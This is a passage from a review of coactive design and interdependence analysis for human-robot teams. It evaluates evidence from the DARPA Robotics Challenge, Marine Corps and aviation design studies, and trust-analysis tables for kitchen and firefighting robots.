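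The evidence still has weaknesses. The evaluators tested several techniques, which raises the odds that one would look significant by chance. The teams that built previews may also have been better at everything else. One group of teams that used simulation had more incidents as well as more successes, perhaps because they got further along the course. The evaluators could hardly have detected an effect from combined displays, since 19 of the 20 teams had one.

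Boston Engineering also reports that its model, based on the Trials, predicted teams' scores at the Finals to within one point 71 per cent of the time. The teams' own forecasts were that close 45 per cent of the time, and random guesses 31 per cent. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because it treats all 81 combinations of guessed and actual scores from 0 to 8 as equally likely, and 25 of those are within one point. The evaluators' rating for "technique" also included the robot's stability, so the rating's link with performance only partly reflects how people and robots interact.

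### Balance as a rival explanation

Stability mattered a great deal. Seven teams had robots that could take a stable pose, such as kneeling on wheels, and not topple if they stopped moving. The other sixteen teams' robots, including IHMC's, always had to balance.

| Measure at the Finals | Stable robots | Balancing robots |
|---|---|---|
| Falls per attempt, moving around | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt, handling objects | 0% | 6.7% |
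| Failed attempts at the door | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Time on the valve, relative to average | 50% | 122% |

The evaluators report all four differences as significant, but their tests treat each attempt as a separate observation. The attempts came from only 23 teams, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The pattern is still strong, since robots with a stable pose took four of the first five places, with IHMC the exception. Stability did not guarantee success, though, as two other stable robots scored no points.

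A stable base also means the operator no longer has to treat every bump as a possible fall. The interdependence table allows for this remedy, since a designer can always improve the performer. In practice, a team that receives a finished robot tends to analyse that robot as it is. IHMC did this very thoroughly with Atlas, but the winning Korean team, KAIST, had a robot that could kneel to give itself a stable base.

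These two teams show that good operation could make up for only some of a robot's weaknesses. On the second day, IHMC took 51 per cent of the average time for the door and KAIST took 32. IHMC's robot, Atlas, swayed from side to side as it walked and could hit the door frame. At the wall, IHMC was faster, at 68 per cent of the average against KAIST's 89. The team had worked around Atlas's main weakness, its walking, by positioning it at the shelf so that it hardly needed to walk between picking up the drill and cutting.

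### When the operator is the weak point

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected voluntary reports from the teams to test two explanations that circulated after the Finals. One was that robots had fallen because they moved too fast. The other, popular in the Japanese press, was that Japan's robots had done badly because they lacked autonomy.

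They found no evidence that speed itself made any robot fall, but hurrying did affect the operators. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The teams used surprisingly similar levels of autonomy, and no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous. Typically the operator pointed out an object, the software refined the estimate of its position, and the robot planned its own movements and kept its balance. When everything went to plan, the operator often only had to point out objects.

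WPI-CMU's members entered the contest thinking that robots were the problem, but came to believe that the problem was the operators, who were responsible for the good performance and for many of the failures. They suggest that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

That is close to the opposite of IHMC's interface, which offered the operator dozens of things to adjust. Yet the same paper reports that operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch between them quickly. On the cinder blocks, a stop button kept WPI-CMU's robot upright, but the robot would have stood with its foot across two blocks until time ran out if the operators had not been able to plan an unusual step. In the simulated contest, IHMC rarely controlled single joints but could not have done without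 that option. These cases suggest that an interface should need very little input during normal work and make fine control available when something goes wrong.

Operator errors do not contradict coactive design, which involves rating the reliability of people as well as machines and asking how the machine can help the people. IHMC's beeping alarm is an example of such help. But this defence means that results give the theory little support, because its supporters can explain any of them. If more automation does well, they can say that the designers supported it properly, and if less does well, that the operator was the right party for the job.

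A robot whose software accepted no help between "start" and "finished" would count against the framework if it did as well, on the same course and with equally good hardware, as a robot whose operators could see and correct its plans. Nobody brought an unassisted robot of this kind to the Finals, so the contests provide evidence about how to share work between a person and a robot, but almost none about whether to share it.

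The DARPA contests also favoured one way of sharing the work, in which the operator placed a virtual model of an object and the robot worked from it. Teams knew the exact dimensions of most objects in advance, so they could prepare these models and practise with them for months. This let IHMC turn the valve with very few new pictures. The approach fails when the model is out of date. The evaluators saw robots go through all the motions of grasping a valve that was beside the hand. In one surprise task, the robot had to move a plug from one socket to another, and no team was seen trying to pick the plug up again after dropping it. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

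### From supplying information to reviewing plans

In the year after the Finals, IHMC made its Atlas robot more autonomous. Engineers built a library of simple behaviours, such as walking to a place or grasping, and combined them into longer ones. In one demonstration, Atlas found balls on the floor and picked them up without help.

Each behaviour contained what IHMC called a coactive layer. The robot sent the operator its current state and planned next action, and the operator could change the behaviour while it was running. If she saw a badly placed footstep, she could pause the robot, move that step and let it continue. If the robot was searching a cluttered room for something she could already see, she could tell it where to look. The team had discovered the need for such corrections in its early grasping scripts of 2013 only after the scripts failed.

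IHMC says this layer made operators trust the system more and made work faster and more reliable, but it did not publish measurements of these gains. It obtained all of that year's results in a laboratory with good lighting, flat floors and an uninterrupted network, without much of what had made the contests difficult.

The team also now said it wanted the robot to complete all the contest tasks autonomously and fairly reliably, while the operator could still intervene. This is compatible with coactive design, but it reverses the emphasis of 2013, when IHMC kept the robot's autonomy to a minimum and was pleased to find that this worked.

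IHMC continued in this direction with its 2022 walking system, in which an operator can approve or reject a plan before the robot executes it. Rejecting a plan gives the robot less guidance than moving a footstep, because it stops a bad plan without showing what a good one would be. It therefore suits a robot whose plans are usually right. The group's 2023 analysis of door opening uses coloured steps and arrows to mark unreliable dependencies. The arrows address a limitation of the original table, which rates each step in its own row. If a robot misjudges where the handle is, its hand will miss even if its grasp is excellent, and a designer who looked only at the row for grasping would try to fix the grasp instead of the robot's estimate of the handle's position.

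Over these ten years, the person's role changed from supplying what the robot lacked to checking what it proposed. In 2013 the robot could not reach for the hose until the operator told it where the hose was, so every attempt required her involvement. A reviewer has less to do, but she has to notice the rare plan that looks wrong when nearly all of them look right. The interdependence has changed from hard to soft, which makes her contribution easier to lose. Before the fall on the cinder blocks, even an expert crew with months of practice looked at a step the robot could not take safely and saw nothing wrong with it.

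## Design reviews in the military and aviation

Outside the founding group, designers have mostly used coactive design on machines that did not exist yet, so it is harder to tell what they achieved. Some produced requirements for what engineers have to build, and some found faults in a particular design. Very few measured whether people did better with the machine. A long list of requirements may not reveal any faults, and correcting a fault may not improve the team's performance.

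### A robot in a Marine fire team

The US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory sponsored Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC), a project to give small infantry units air and ground robots that would work alongside the Marines and reduce their mental load. Officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School in California developed much of the concept in their theses.

Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, applied the method to planning and supervising a reconnaissance mission. He justifies this choice by citing the acclaim Johnson had won in the DARPA contests, which is a weak reason because the team's success had several possible causes. His tables include mission profiles for six teams: a Marine alone, an air vehicle alone, a ground vehicle alone, a Marine with either vehicle, and a Marine with both. They leave out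 only the two vehicles working together without a Marine. That combination would raise the question of authority among machines, on which Zach recommends more research.

Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, studied a faster and more dangerous job, how a four-man fire team responds when it meets the enemy. For later research, they suggest adding a robot to a full team of four, so in their own study the robot presumably takes one of the four places.

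Wilcox and Chenoweth based their breakdown of the work on Marine Corps doctrine for patrols. The team first has to decide what kind of contact it has made: an ambush from near or far, a chance meeting, or an enemy it has only observed. It then assaults, breaks contact or seeks cover. They made interdependence analysis tables for both the decisions and the actions, down to steps such as returning fire, identifying suitable cover and occupying it.

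Using doctrine saves the analyst much of the work of dividing up a job. But the Marines wrote this doctrine for teams of people, and a different drill might suit a team that can risk losing a robot to gunfire. An analyst who puts a robot in a human's place in the drill comes close to the substitution myth. Wilcox and Chenoweth's ideas for further research go beyond the existing drill and include making the robot the base of the formation and using it as a quick reaction force.

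One of their examples concerns planning a route. The Marine may be better at planning it, while the robot has a better picture of the situation. If the robot shares that picture, the Marine can plan a route for the whole team. With illustrative ratings, the example looks like this in the table:

| Capacity needed to plan a route | Marine performs | Robot supports | Robot performs | Marine supports |
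|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know where the enemy, the team and the cover are | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Choose a way through | Green | Red | Yellow | Yellow |

The Marine's weakness is in the upper row, where the robot can help him, so the designer might choose to support that relationship. The robot then has to show him the positions in a form he can take in under fire (observability). He has to know how often the picture changes and what the robot will do while he is deciding (predictability). He also has to be able to give the robot his route as an instruction it can follow, and to change it on the way (directability).

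In combat, a robot that keeps its teammates informed by radio may also give away its position, a problem the soda robot's designer did not face. The unit may be unable to safely transmit enough information to give teammates the observability they need. Both theses leave this problem for later work, Zach's under emissions protection and Wilcox and Chenoweth's under communications security.

The ratings are also less certain than they were for the rover or for collision avoidance, because the robot does not exist yet and cannot be tested. A green cell in its column is therefore a forecast or an instruction to the engineers. Wilcox and Chenoweth used their analysis to separate areas where existing robots could already help from areas that needed more development. This is a reasonable use of uncertain ratings, because a sponsor can use the results to decide where to spend money. Like Zach, they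 produced requirements and priorities. Neither thesis includes measurements of how a fire team performed with a robot, and researchers on the project were still working out how to measure this.

### A drone launched from a crewed aircraft

A later group at the same school added a simulation. In *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*, Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022) studied a future aircraft whose crew would launch a drone in flight and use it to look for targets and coordinate strikes, with a ground control station as the third party. Their 17 interdependence tables covered the mission from the first analysis to the work after landing. Each compared two team alternatives, and the group derived requirements from the analysis.

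The researchers' simulation had a pilot's and a co-pilot's station in a virtual South China Sea, with a separate control station standing in for the one on the ground. They planned their measurements around five issues: observability, targeting, susceptibility, mobility and the mental side of the work. These mostly concern whether the aircraft, drone and crew can carry out the mission. The five do not include predictability or directability.

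Drake and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. They list the project's products as requirements, a system architecture, a conceptual design and insights into teaming, and do not mention a gain in performance. To show that the interdependence tables improved the design, they would have needed crews to fly the same mission with and without the features derived from the tables.

### Getting the knowledge from the people who do the job

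The earlier examples showed that the method needs somebody who knows where the work goes wrong. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, developed a way to get this knowledge through interviews. In the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research on human-machine teams and sorted its advice under ten themes: observability, predictability, directability, directing attention, exploring possible solutions, adaptability, calibrated trust, common ground, information presentation, and the design process.

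McDermott and colleagues define the three criteria more narrowly than Johnson's group does, covering only how the person observes, predicts and directs the machine. The information the machine needs about the person falls mainly under common ground, and the machine's warnings fall under directing attention. A designer who took only the three criteria from their version would therefore lose much of the mutual help that coactive design is meant to support.

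An interview lasts about 90 minutes. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned machine, assures the expert that it will not replace them, and asks about their hardest tasks and the automation they already use. The remaining hour goes to questions linked to the themes. In shortened form, some of them are:

| Theme | Question |
|---|---|
| Observability | When were you confused about what your system was doing? |
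| Predictability | What do you need to know about what might happen next, and how far ahead? |
| Directability | When the situation changes, what must you understand to redirect the machine? |
| Directing attention | When did you miss something important because it did not stand out? |
| Calibrated trust | In which conditions does your system give unreliable information? |
| Common ground | When were you so overloaded that you had to ask for help? |

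The analysts then label each useful statement with the themes it concerns, using at most two or three labels. In interviews about a planning tool for Army battalions, one person wanted to override the software's analysis of a route, which the analysts labelled as directability. The intelligence officer might know, for example, that a dry creek bed on the route becomes impassable after three days of rain. A developer could turn the statement into a requirement that planners be able to mark ground as impassable and have the software plan again. The pilot who sees a glider has similar knowledge but no way to enter it into her collision-avoidance system.

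Analysts can also make a general requirement specific. One general requirement is that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks to achieve operational goals. McDermott and colleagues turn this into two requirements for a telescope that runs itself: the operator can change the pattern in which it scans the sky, and can intervene if it starts to close its dome. An engineer can test for these two abilities, but the general requirement is too vague to test.

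The guide recommends at least three to five experts for each role. A system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would thus need at least nine interviews, which would take about 13.5 hours before the analysis starts. That is a modest amount of time for a military system, and interviews are a good way to find problems that people have already met. They are less suited to finding problems that a new machine will create, since the experts have to imagine working with it. An interdependence table works better here because it makes the designer consider help that nobody has given or received before. A designer could sensibly use the interviews to fill in the table.

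Like the colours in the table, the labels depend on judgement. McDermott and colleagues consider requirements work usually too short on time for formal checks of agreement between analysts, but make an exception when the analysts' interpretations vary widely. Two teams could therefore derive different requirements from the same interviews.

### Rating a prototype for unmanned vehicles

The guide also includes a heuristic evaluation, a structured review of a system that people can already use. For each theme, the user rates the system as high, medium or low and notes what it does well and what it should do better. The user then chooses the three themes that matter most for that system.

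MITRE tried the evaluation in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype with which military laboratories from the United States and allied countries studied the command of many unmanned vehicles. Its operators call "plays", prepared behaviours that they can adapt, and software agents work out the details. The review found strengths and faults:

| Theme | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
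| Observability | A progress bar showed what the agent was working on | No reason given when the system started a play by itself, or when it could not meet a user's preference |
| Directability | Operators could quickly pause or cancel a play | Quick ways to move vehicles between plays, and to cancel and recall plays |
| Adaptability | Vehicles rerouted around newly restricted airspace | Vehicles with failed sensors carried on until the operator noticed |

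This is good evidence that the criteria can help people find faults. The complaints are specific enough for a programmer to act on, and they concern a prototype that already did many things well. But McDermott and colleagues do not report whether anyone corrected the faults or whether operators then performed better. They also did not compare the criteria with an ordinary usability review, which might just as easily have found a play that starts without explanation.

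The choice of heading can affect the remedy. McDermott and colleagues put the failed sensors under adaptability and suggest that software agents intervene and notify the operator. An analyst who put the same fault under observability might suggest a simpler remedy, an alarm that leaves the decision to the operator. Choosing between the two remedies would require considering how many vehicles one person can handle.

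The team had designed the evaluation as a written questionnaire, but in the trial the answers became shorter and less useful as people worked through it, so the guide now recommends an interview. The printed form has no rating for directability, one of the three criteria, although the trial reported on it and the closing question lists it. This is probably an oversight, but anyone who uses the form as printed will skip that criterion.

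A rating from low to high can also suggest that more is always better, while Johnson and colleagues ask only for enough to support a chosen relationship. That amount is hard to quantify, and *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey of the field, lists as an open question how much of each criterion different tasks require. The form's open-ended questions are much more useful than its ratings, because a "medium" rating for observability doesn't show whether the operator lacks anything.

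### SafeTeam's version for non-specialists

SafeTeam, a European project, adapted the criteria for aviation companies without specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes the project's method. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's listing of research results, the project's three cases were assistants for en-route operations, unstable landing approaches, and assessing the risks of drone flights.

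SafeTeam praises coactive design for treating the human contribution as equal to the machine's, but raises three objections. The initial task analysis can be too expensive. The method also does not account for organisations giving people more work when a new tool makes their old work easier. Help that depends on a pilot having a spare moment may then disappear. Finally, the workflow includes no step for returning to the analysis if the chosen technology proves impossible to build.

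The objection about extra work is the most serious, because an interdependence table describes the team at one moment and the airline may change the job later. The objection about technology is weaker because Johnson and colleagues expect designers to repeat the whole process, so an impossible mechanism would come up again, though perhaps later than it should.

The project's own method keeps the task analysis but simplifies the later steps. A team draws the current work as a tree of tasks, changes the tree to include the proposed assistant, and then checks the affected tasks for risks. The design principles and risk questions cover observability, predictability and directability, but the method has no coloured columns for performers and supporters. The instructions include having agents share their status and intentions and making sure a person can redirect them.

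SafeTeam also describes a rule for when to stop splitting tasks, which Johnson and colleagues left vague. The analyst stops when

probability of failure × cost of failure

is acceptably small. Suppose that a step fails once in 100 flights and each failure costs a minute. The expected cost is 0.6 seconds per flight, so there is little reason to analyse the step further. A step that fails once in 100,000 flights might still deserve the effort if the aircraft could run off the runway. As SafeTeam admits, an analyst can rarely know either number and has to estimate both.

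The developers hoped for 80 per cent of the results at 20 per cent of the cost, but they described the final version as untested when they published it in September 2023.

### What the review of the approach assistant found

The approach assistant most clearly shows the strengths and limits of such a review. Before landing, an aircraft has to reach a stable speed, rate of descent, alignment and configuration by a set height. If it has not, the crew should break off the landing and go around. The assistant uses machine learning to predict, before the aircraft reaches that height, whether the approach will be unstable.

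The team held six workshops and interviews in April and May 2023 and turned the answers into requirements, which it recorded in SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023). The framework report then uses the assistant as its example of a risk assessment. These are some of the entries:

| Task | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant predicts an unstable approach | A false alarm causes an unnecessary go-around; a missed case makes a dangerous approach seem safe | To be decided |
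| Pilot monitors speed | The pilot becomes complacent; limits that are too strict cause nuisance alerts | Regular training; suitable alert limits |
| One pilot tells the other the plan | Unclear communication | Training; standard terms |

The assessment found plausible risks before the simulator tests, including effects on tasks that the assistant does not perform. For example, a pilot still monitors the speed but may do it less carefully because the assistant also monitors it, as can happen with collision-avoidance alerts. But the proposed remedies are weak. The most important risk, a wrong prediction, has none yet, and "suitable alert limits" only restates the problem. At this stage, the project had produced requirements and identified possible faults.

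### Four pilots in a simulator

Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) then tested the assistant in a research simulator in Munich, as reported in *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches*. Four airline pilots flew six approaches each, three with the assistant and three without, in random order. Some approaches were routine. In others, controllers told the pilot to keep up speed until late in the approach or offered a shortcut, which left less time to slow down.

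| Measure | Assistant off | Assistant on | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' rating of their own awareness (1 to 11) | 8.19 | 9.56 | p = 0.013 |
| Pilots' rating of their workload (0 to 20) | 6.51 | 7.85 | p = 0.142, not significant |

The rise in awareness is the only statistically significant improvement in any of these design projects. It is based on ratings by four people who knew when the assistant was on, and people can overestimate their own awareness, as the drivers in the Macquarie study did. The workload result does not rule out that the assistant added effort, since the average rating went up and six of the 24 ratings were incomplete.

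Beller and colleagues conclude that the assistant could make pilots more likely to go around when they should. They also found that when the approach was too fast, it did not fully achieve its other aim of preventing avoidable go-arounds. They acknowledge that the trial was too small to test either aim directly. The trial also compared flying with the assistant to flying without one, so the gain cannot be credited to the three criteria. That would have required the same pilots to fly with a second assistant designed without the criteria.

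The interviews after the flights were more informative about the design. The pilots liked the position and colours of the message, but it only told them to stabilise, not what was wrong. One said that working out which value was wrong would take three more seconds in a busy moment. American investigators had the same complaint about traffic alerts that do not tell pilots where to look.

Another pilot thought that a warning four nautical miles from the runway came too late to be useful, and preferred six. The descent rate supports his view. On a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft descends about 318 feet per nautical mile, so it is about 3.1 miles out when it passes 1,000 feet, the height at which these pilots had to be stable. At 150 knots in still air, it reaches that height about 20 seconds after a warning at four miles, and about 70 seconds after one at six. Three seconds of searching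 would take up about a seventh of those 20 seconds.

Neither complaint appears in the example risk table. The framework includes questions about delays and about explaining decisions, so its users could have found both problems on paper, without a simulator. They would have had to ask how many seconds the pilot had left, which is easy to miss when the table lists only tasks and dependencies.

Naming the cause would have taken more than displaying the five inputs that had most influenced each prediction, which the software already recorded. In one sample record, for an approach that it predicted would be stable, the most influential input was the air pressure, and the date was also among the five, neither of which a pilot can change. Displaying these inputs would have made the model more transparent without telling the pilot what he had asked to know, which was whether to correct the speed,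 the descent or something else he controls.

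## A firefighting robot and the question of trust

In the original interdependence analysis table, the designer rates what each party can do. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, argue that capacity alone does not determine who should do what. A cook may know how to peel potatoes but refuse, and safety rules may forbid a kitchen robot that can chop them to hold a knife. In their version of the table, the designer also considers whether each party will do the task and whether outside conditions and rules allow it.

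The critics have close ties to the founders of coactive design. Jonker co-authored the 2014 paper on it, and Johnson discussed the new work with Centeio Jorge at an early stage. In 2021, Johnson and Bradshaw had also proposed adding trust to the table. Centeio Jorge and colleagues object that this proposal covers only trust in the performer. They also argue that trust is easier to assess and update when it is divided into parts.

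They take the parts from Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi's models, which treat trust as a belief that somebody will do a particular task successfully in a particular context. A person can hold such a belief about a machine, and a machine can hold one about a person, for instance when its software has to choose whom to call for help.

Willingness depends on the role as well as the person. Someone may be happy to carry a light box alone and object to carrying it with a robot, but welcome the same robot's help with a heavy box. Permission depends on the circumstances. For example, a robot might be allowed to use a knife in an empty kitchen but not when a person is beside it.

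### Making french fries

The worked example has one person, one machine and four tasks: washing, peeling, chopping and frying. The machine is not allowed to hold a knife. The person does not know how to fry and is afraid of burns. She will peel potatoes, but not if she is the only one peeling.

For each task, the designer answers the three questions with a tick or a cross for each of three options: the person working alone, the machine working alone, and the two working jointly. Any cross rules that option out. The remaining options determine which of five team configurations are feasible: either party alone, either party with the other's support, or both as joint performers.

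| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Jointly | Feasible configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | Yes | Yes | Yes | All five |
| Peel | No, she will not | Yes | Yes | Machine alone; machine with her support; joint |
| Chop | Yes | No, the rule forbids it | No, the rule forbids it | Person alone |
| Fry | No, she cannot and will not | Yes | No, she cannot and will not | Machine alone |

Four tasks with five configurations each give 5⁴ = 625 possible plans. Rating capacity alone would rule out only the plans in which the person takes part in frying, leaving 5 × 5 × 5 × 1 = 125. Including willingness and permission leaves 5 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 15. The example was designed to show this difference, but real kitchens and fire stations plausibly have similar constraints.

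The peeling row can be read two ways. Centeio Jorge and colleagues define "person with support" as a case where she could also do the task alone, which rules it out here because she refuses to peel alone. But they also state that support is possible whenever joint work is possible, which would allow it and raise the total to 20 plans. She objected to being the only one peeling, so the second reading may suit her better.

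Their term for joint work, "mandatory joint", also causes problems. They class it as hard interdependence, but the designer may choose it for washing, which either party could do alone. One participant in the later evaluation reasonably asked how peeling could be mandatory joint work.

### From 24 cells to nine

An earlier version of the table had separate ratings for every role, including supporter, and needed 24 entries per task. Centeio Jorge and colleagues tried it with four researchers in human-machine interaction, interviewed in pairs. Each pair spent an hour and a half filling in the table for a similar job (frying vegetables) and answering questions about it. The participants were interested in using the method in their own research, but found the table overwhelming, disliked its colour code and thought some of its categories overlapped.

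The final version needs nine entries per task, so the fries example takes 36 instead of 96, but the shorter table records less detail. A tick for joint work implies that each party can support the other, and a cross implies that neither can. In the vegetable scenario, the person was willing to wash but not to support the machine's washing, because she thought her help was unnecessary. The designer cannot record in this table that she would accept help but not give it.

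Similarly, the ban on knives keeps the machine from helping with the chopping at all, even though it could carry away the chopped pieces without touching a knife.

Replacing colours with ticks also removes the distinction between doing a task and doing it reliably. A pilot and a collision-avoidance system that each sometimes miss an aircraft would both get a tick for detecting it, so the table would no longer show the designer the main reason for having both keep watch. Two people in the later focus group wanted answers other than yes and no. Centeio Jorge and colleagues accept that the cells should also show how sure the analyst is, but leave this for later work.

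### A robot in a burning building

The second evaluation was an online focus group of two firefighters and three researchers who study teams of people and software agents. The firefighters' department has a robot, called Rob in the study, that can send live video and put out fires. A firefighter drives it with a tablet. The group had to imagine that Rob could also move by itself.

In the scenario, people are trapped in a building that firefighters cannot enter. Rob can go in, either choosing its own route or being steered remotely by a firefighter. It can scan the rooms and offer an analysis, but a firefighter has to check the scans. The job has four tasks: plan the route, move, scan, and interpret the scan. The group had 20 minutes to fill in one table together while thinking aloud.

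Four of the five participants said the method supports planning, and four said it could help in designing the robot. Three praised the table's structure. Two singled out the column for outside conditions. One of them did so because new rules such as the EU's AI Act may forbid a team that is technically possible. That participant liked being able to tell people that a machine is able and willing, "but we just cannot let that AI do that right now".

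The group complained mainly about unclear definitions. They also wanted criteria for choosing among the feasible configurations, since the table gives no basis for preferring one over another. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had prepared a side table for workload and similar factors for the paired interviews, but learned that real figures, such as the workload of chopping ten potatoes, would be very hard to get.

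One participant would not use the method in rapidly changing situations, a concern that applies to the firefighting scenario itself. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest writing the context into the task, as in "hold a knife while a person is nearby", so that the answers stay valid. This makes the table grow quickly. If three yes-or-no conditions mattered to every task, four rows would become 4 × 2³ = 32, and 36 entries would become 288.

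The paper describes the results as positive overall, with more favourable comments than unfavourable ones. That balance means little, because the researchers asked each participant for one thing they liked best and one they liked least. The session is better evidence that people who work with such robots find permission worth discussing separately. It involved only five people and one table, and did not test whether the table leads to a better team or improves on the original table.

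### Who is driving?

The group spent much of its time discussing definitions. The analysts marked 23 remarks as being about the definition of a role, 11 about the definition of a task and 10 about the definition of the three questions, with some remarks counted more than once.

Participants disagreed most clearly about remote driving. One thought that Rob under remote control was joint work rather than human work. Another thought it sounded like human support. One can also argue that the firefighter is the only performer and Rob is her tool. The earlier rover example gives a fourth answer, since a person steering from another room counts as the performer and the robot supports her.

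The choice affects what the designer builds. If the firefighter is the performer, the designer will probably start with what she needs to see to steer. If Rob is the performer and she supports it, the designer has to consider when Rob will need her help and how she can interrupt it. The choice even affects whether she can be the performer at all. A firefighter who cannot enter the building cannot move through it herself, but she can drive a robot through it from the street.

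Centeio Jorge and colleagues blame the disagreement on imprecise tasks and recommend splitting them further, for example into deciding the next movement, which either party can do, and physically changing position, which only the robot can do. This would help, but the group already had separate rows for planning the route and moving, and still disagreed. A firefighter using a tablet decides and steers with the same thumb movement. Agreeing on a written description of what each role would involve in each row, before rating starts, might help more than another split.

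The study has one figure for agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, and it is easy to misread. It measures how far two analysts agreed when they labelled the transcript of the discussion, after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0.65 means that the analysts agreed on 72 per cent of the remarks, if chance alone would make them agree on 20 per cent. This value counts as substantial on one published scale and moderate on another. Kappa does not measure whether two teams would fill in the same table for Rob. The analysts, one of whom was not an expert, disagreed mostly over remarks about definitions, so they shared some of the participants' difficulty.

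The five participants agreed on their finished table, but they had made it together. Measuring repeatability would require several teams to fill in the table separately, followed by a kappa calculation for the cells. The remote-driving dispute suggests that agreement would be poor for any row in which one party acts through the other, in both the original table and the new one. Analysts can test a robot to resolve a disagreement about its reliability, but no test will resolve a disagreement about what "support" means.

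This may not matter much for a design team in one room, and one participant valued the table for starting discussions. It matters more if teammates, including machines, keep such tables and compare them to find mismatched beliefs, as Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose. If Rob's table and the firefighter's differ on who can move through the building, the two may disagree about the building, or they may only interpret the word "joint" differently.

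### Whether the three criteria are enough for trust

Coactive design already has an account of trust. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) say that people tend either to trust automation blindly or to reject it, largely because the technology gives them few ways to adjust their trust. Observability and predictability help people judge what a machine is good and bad at. Directability also helps, because people are more confident in a teammate whose actions they can limit or quickly change. Without these qualities, a machine has what Johnson and Vera call "invisible incompetence". One of their examples is an image classifier that can be fooled by tiny changes in the data.

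They treat explanation as part of the same problem. They think the need for DARPA's explainable AI programme shows that design choices can prevent coordination, and that the remedy includes new learning methods as well as better screens. Their simplest example is the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The first model moved at random, bumping into things. A later one maps the room and plans a route, and its owner can see which areas it has cleaned, learn how long the job will take, and schedule it. The first model had no plan, so a screen alone could hardly have shown its owner when it would finish.

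The kitchen robot example supports an objection to this view. Even if the robot's owner can see everything it is doing, knows what it will do next and can stop it with a word, the robot is still not allowed to hold the knife. The person at the sink may be just as easy to read and talk to, and still not want to peel alone. According to this objection, the three criteria describe how well two parties can work together once somebody has chosen their roles, while willingness and permission help determine which roles are open to them.

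A defender of the criteria could treat willingness as a matter of predictability, which for Johnson and Vera covers intentions as well as actions. If the person always refuses to peel alone, the machine can plan for it. But a designer needs to know about the refusal, and the reason for it, before there is any behaviour to observe. Training may help somebody who cannot fry, while somebody who is afraid of hot oil may need a splash guard or a different job.

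Directability can account for permission when the team sets its own limits, since those limits are a kind of standing instruction. But when a rule comes from outside the team, more directability makes it easier to breach, because a machine that obeys its operator in everything will pick up the knife when she tells it to, even if the rule forbids it.

One could also broaden the definition of capacity to include permission and colour the machine red for chopping. The design would be the same, but the table would no longer show whether an engineer or a regulator could change the rating.

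The most convincing reply is that the two methods serve different purposes. Willingness and permission narrow down who could take which role, and the three criteria then determine what the designer has to build for the chosen roles. The new table has no columns for this second step, so a tick for joint work between Rob and a firefighter does not show that smoke will blind the camera she is steering by. But this reply gives up the stronger claim that trust depends only on the three criteria, since a machine can be unfit for a task and make that perfectly observable. The criteria help people find out how far to trust a machine and limit the damage if they are wrong.

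Willingness is also much easier to apply to people than to machines. In the fries example, every limit on willingness concerns the person. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat machines as agents that have intentions and choose among possible actions, but a designer who finds a kitchen robot "unwilling" to peel would normally change its program. The method also assumes that whoever fills in the table knows what everyone is willing to do, but it is difficult to get honest answers from people. A firefighter, for example, may not want to put her fears in a document that her commander reads.

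### What Verhagen's experiments add

Experiments at Delft are relevant to both sides of the argument. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) distinguishes transparency, which is disclosing information, from explainability, which is clarifying it. A list of the approach assistant's inputs would have given pilots transparency without explanation. Observability includes both, but designers who think only of displays tend to disclose information without clarifying it.

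Another experiment in the dissertation examined how people adjust their trust under different kinds of interdependence. Verhagen found first evidence that the kind matters, and that acting jointly with a machine helps people judge it more accurately. This agrees with Johnson and Vera's view that trust develops while teammates depend on each other. It also means that choosing who works with whom affects trust, regardless of what the interface displays. For example, someone carrying a stretcher with a robot would soon learn things about its grip that a status display might never show.

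The experiments on morally sensitive decisions give the objection more support. People preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. This preference may not reflect doubt about the agent's competence, so better evidence of competence might not change it. People also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. Johnson's group could count such an explanation as directability, as they do a warning. But here it affected how people saw their own part in the decision, which is different from how much they trusted the machine.

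Verhagen also designed TEAMS, a system in which a firefighting robot proposes an intermediate destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. This bears on the dispute about remote driving, because the firefighter does not have to steer through smoke by camera. TEAMS separates planning from moving, as the table does, and the firefighter knows where the robot is going before it arrives. Verhagen had non-experts and people from the field evaluate videos of the system, and concludes that it needs better software, further refinement with its users and training for them. Even if the robot explains its route clearly, the fire service has to decide whether the robot may choose by itself which of two rooms to search first when people may be dying in both.

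## Joint activity graphs and robot teams in capture the flag

Designers finish an interdependence analysis table before the work begins, so a robot searching a building with a partner cannot use it to find out which rooms the partner has checked or whether to report a blocked corridor. In *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), Vignati, Johnson and colleagues at IHMC turned part of the analysis into joint activity graphs, machine-readable descriptions of joint work that software can use while the team is acting. A program called the JAG Engine reads the graphs and helps steer each member of the team.

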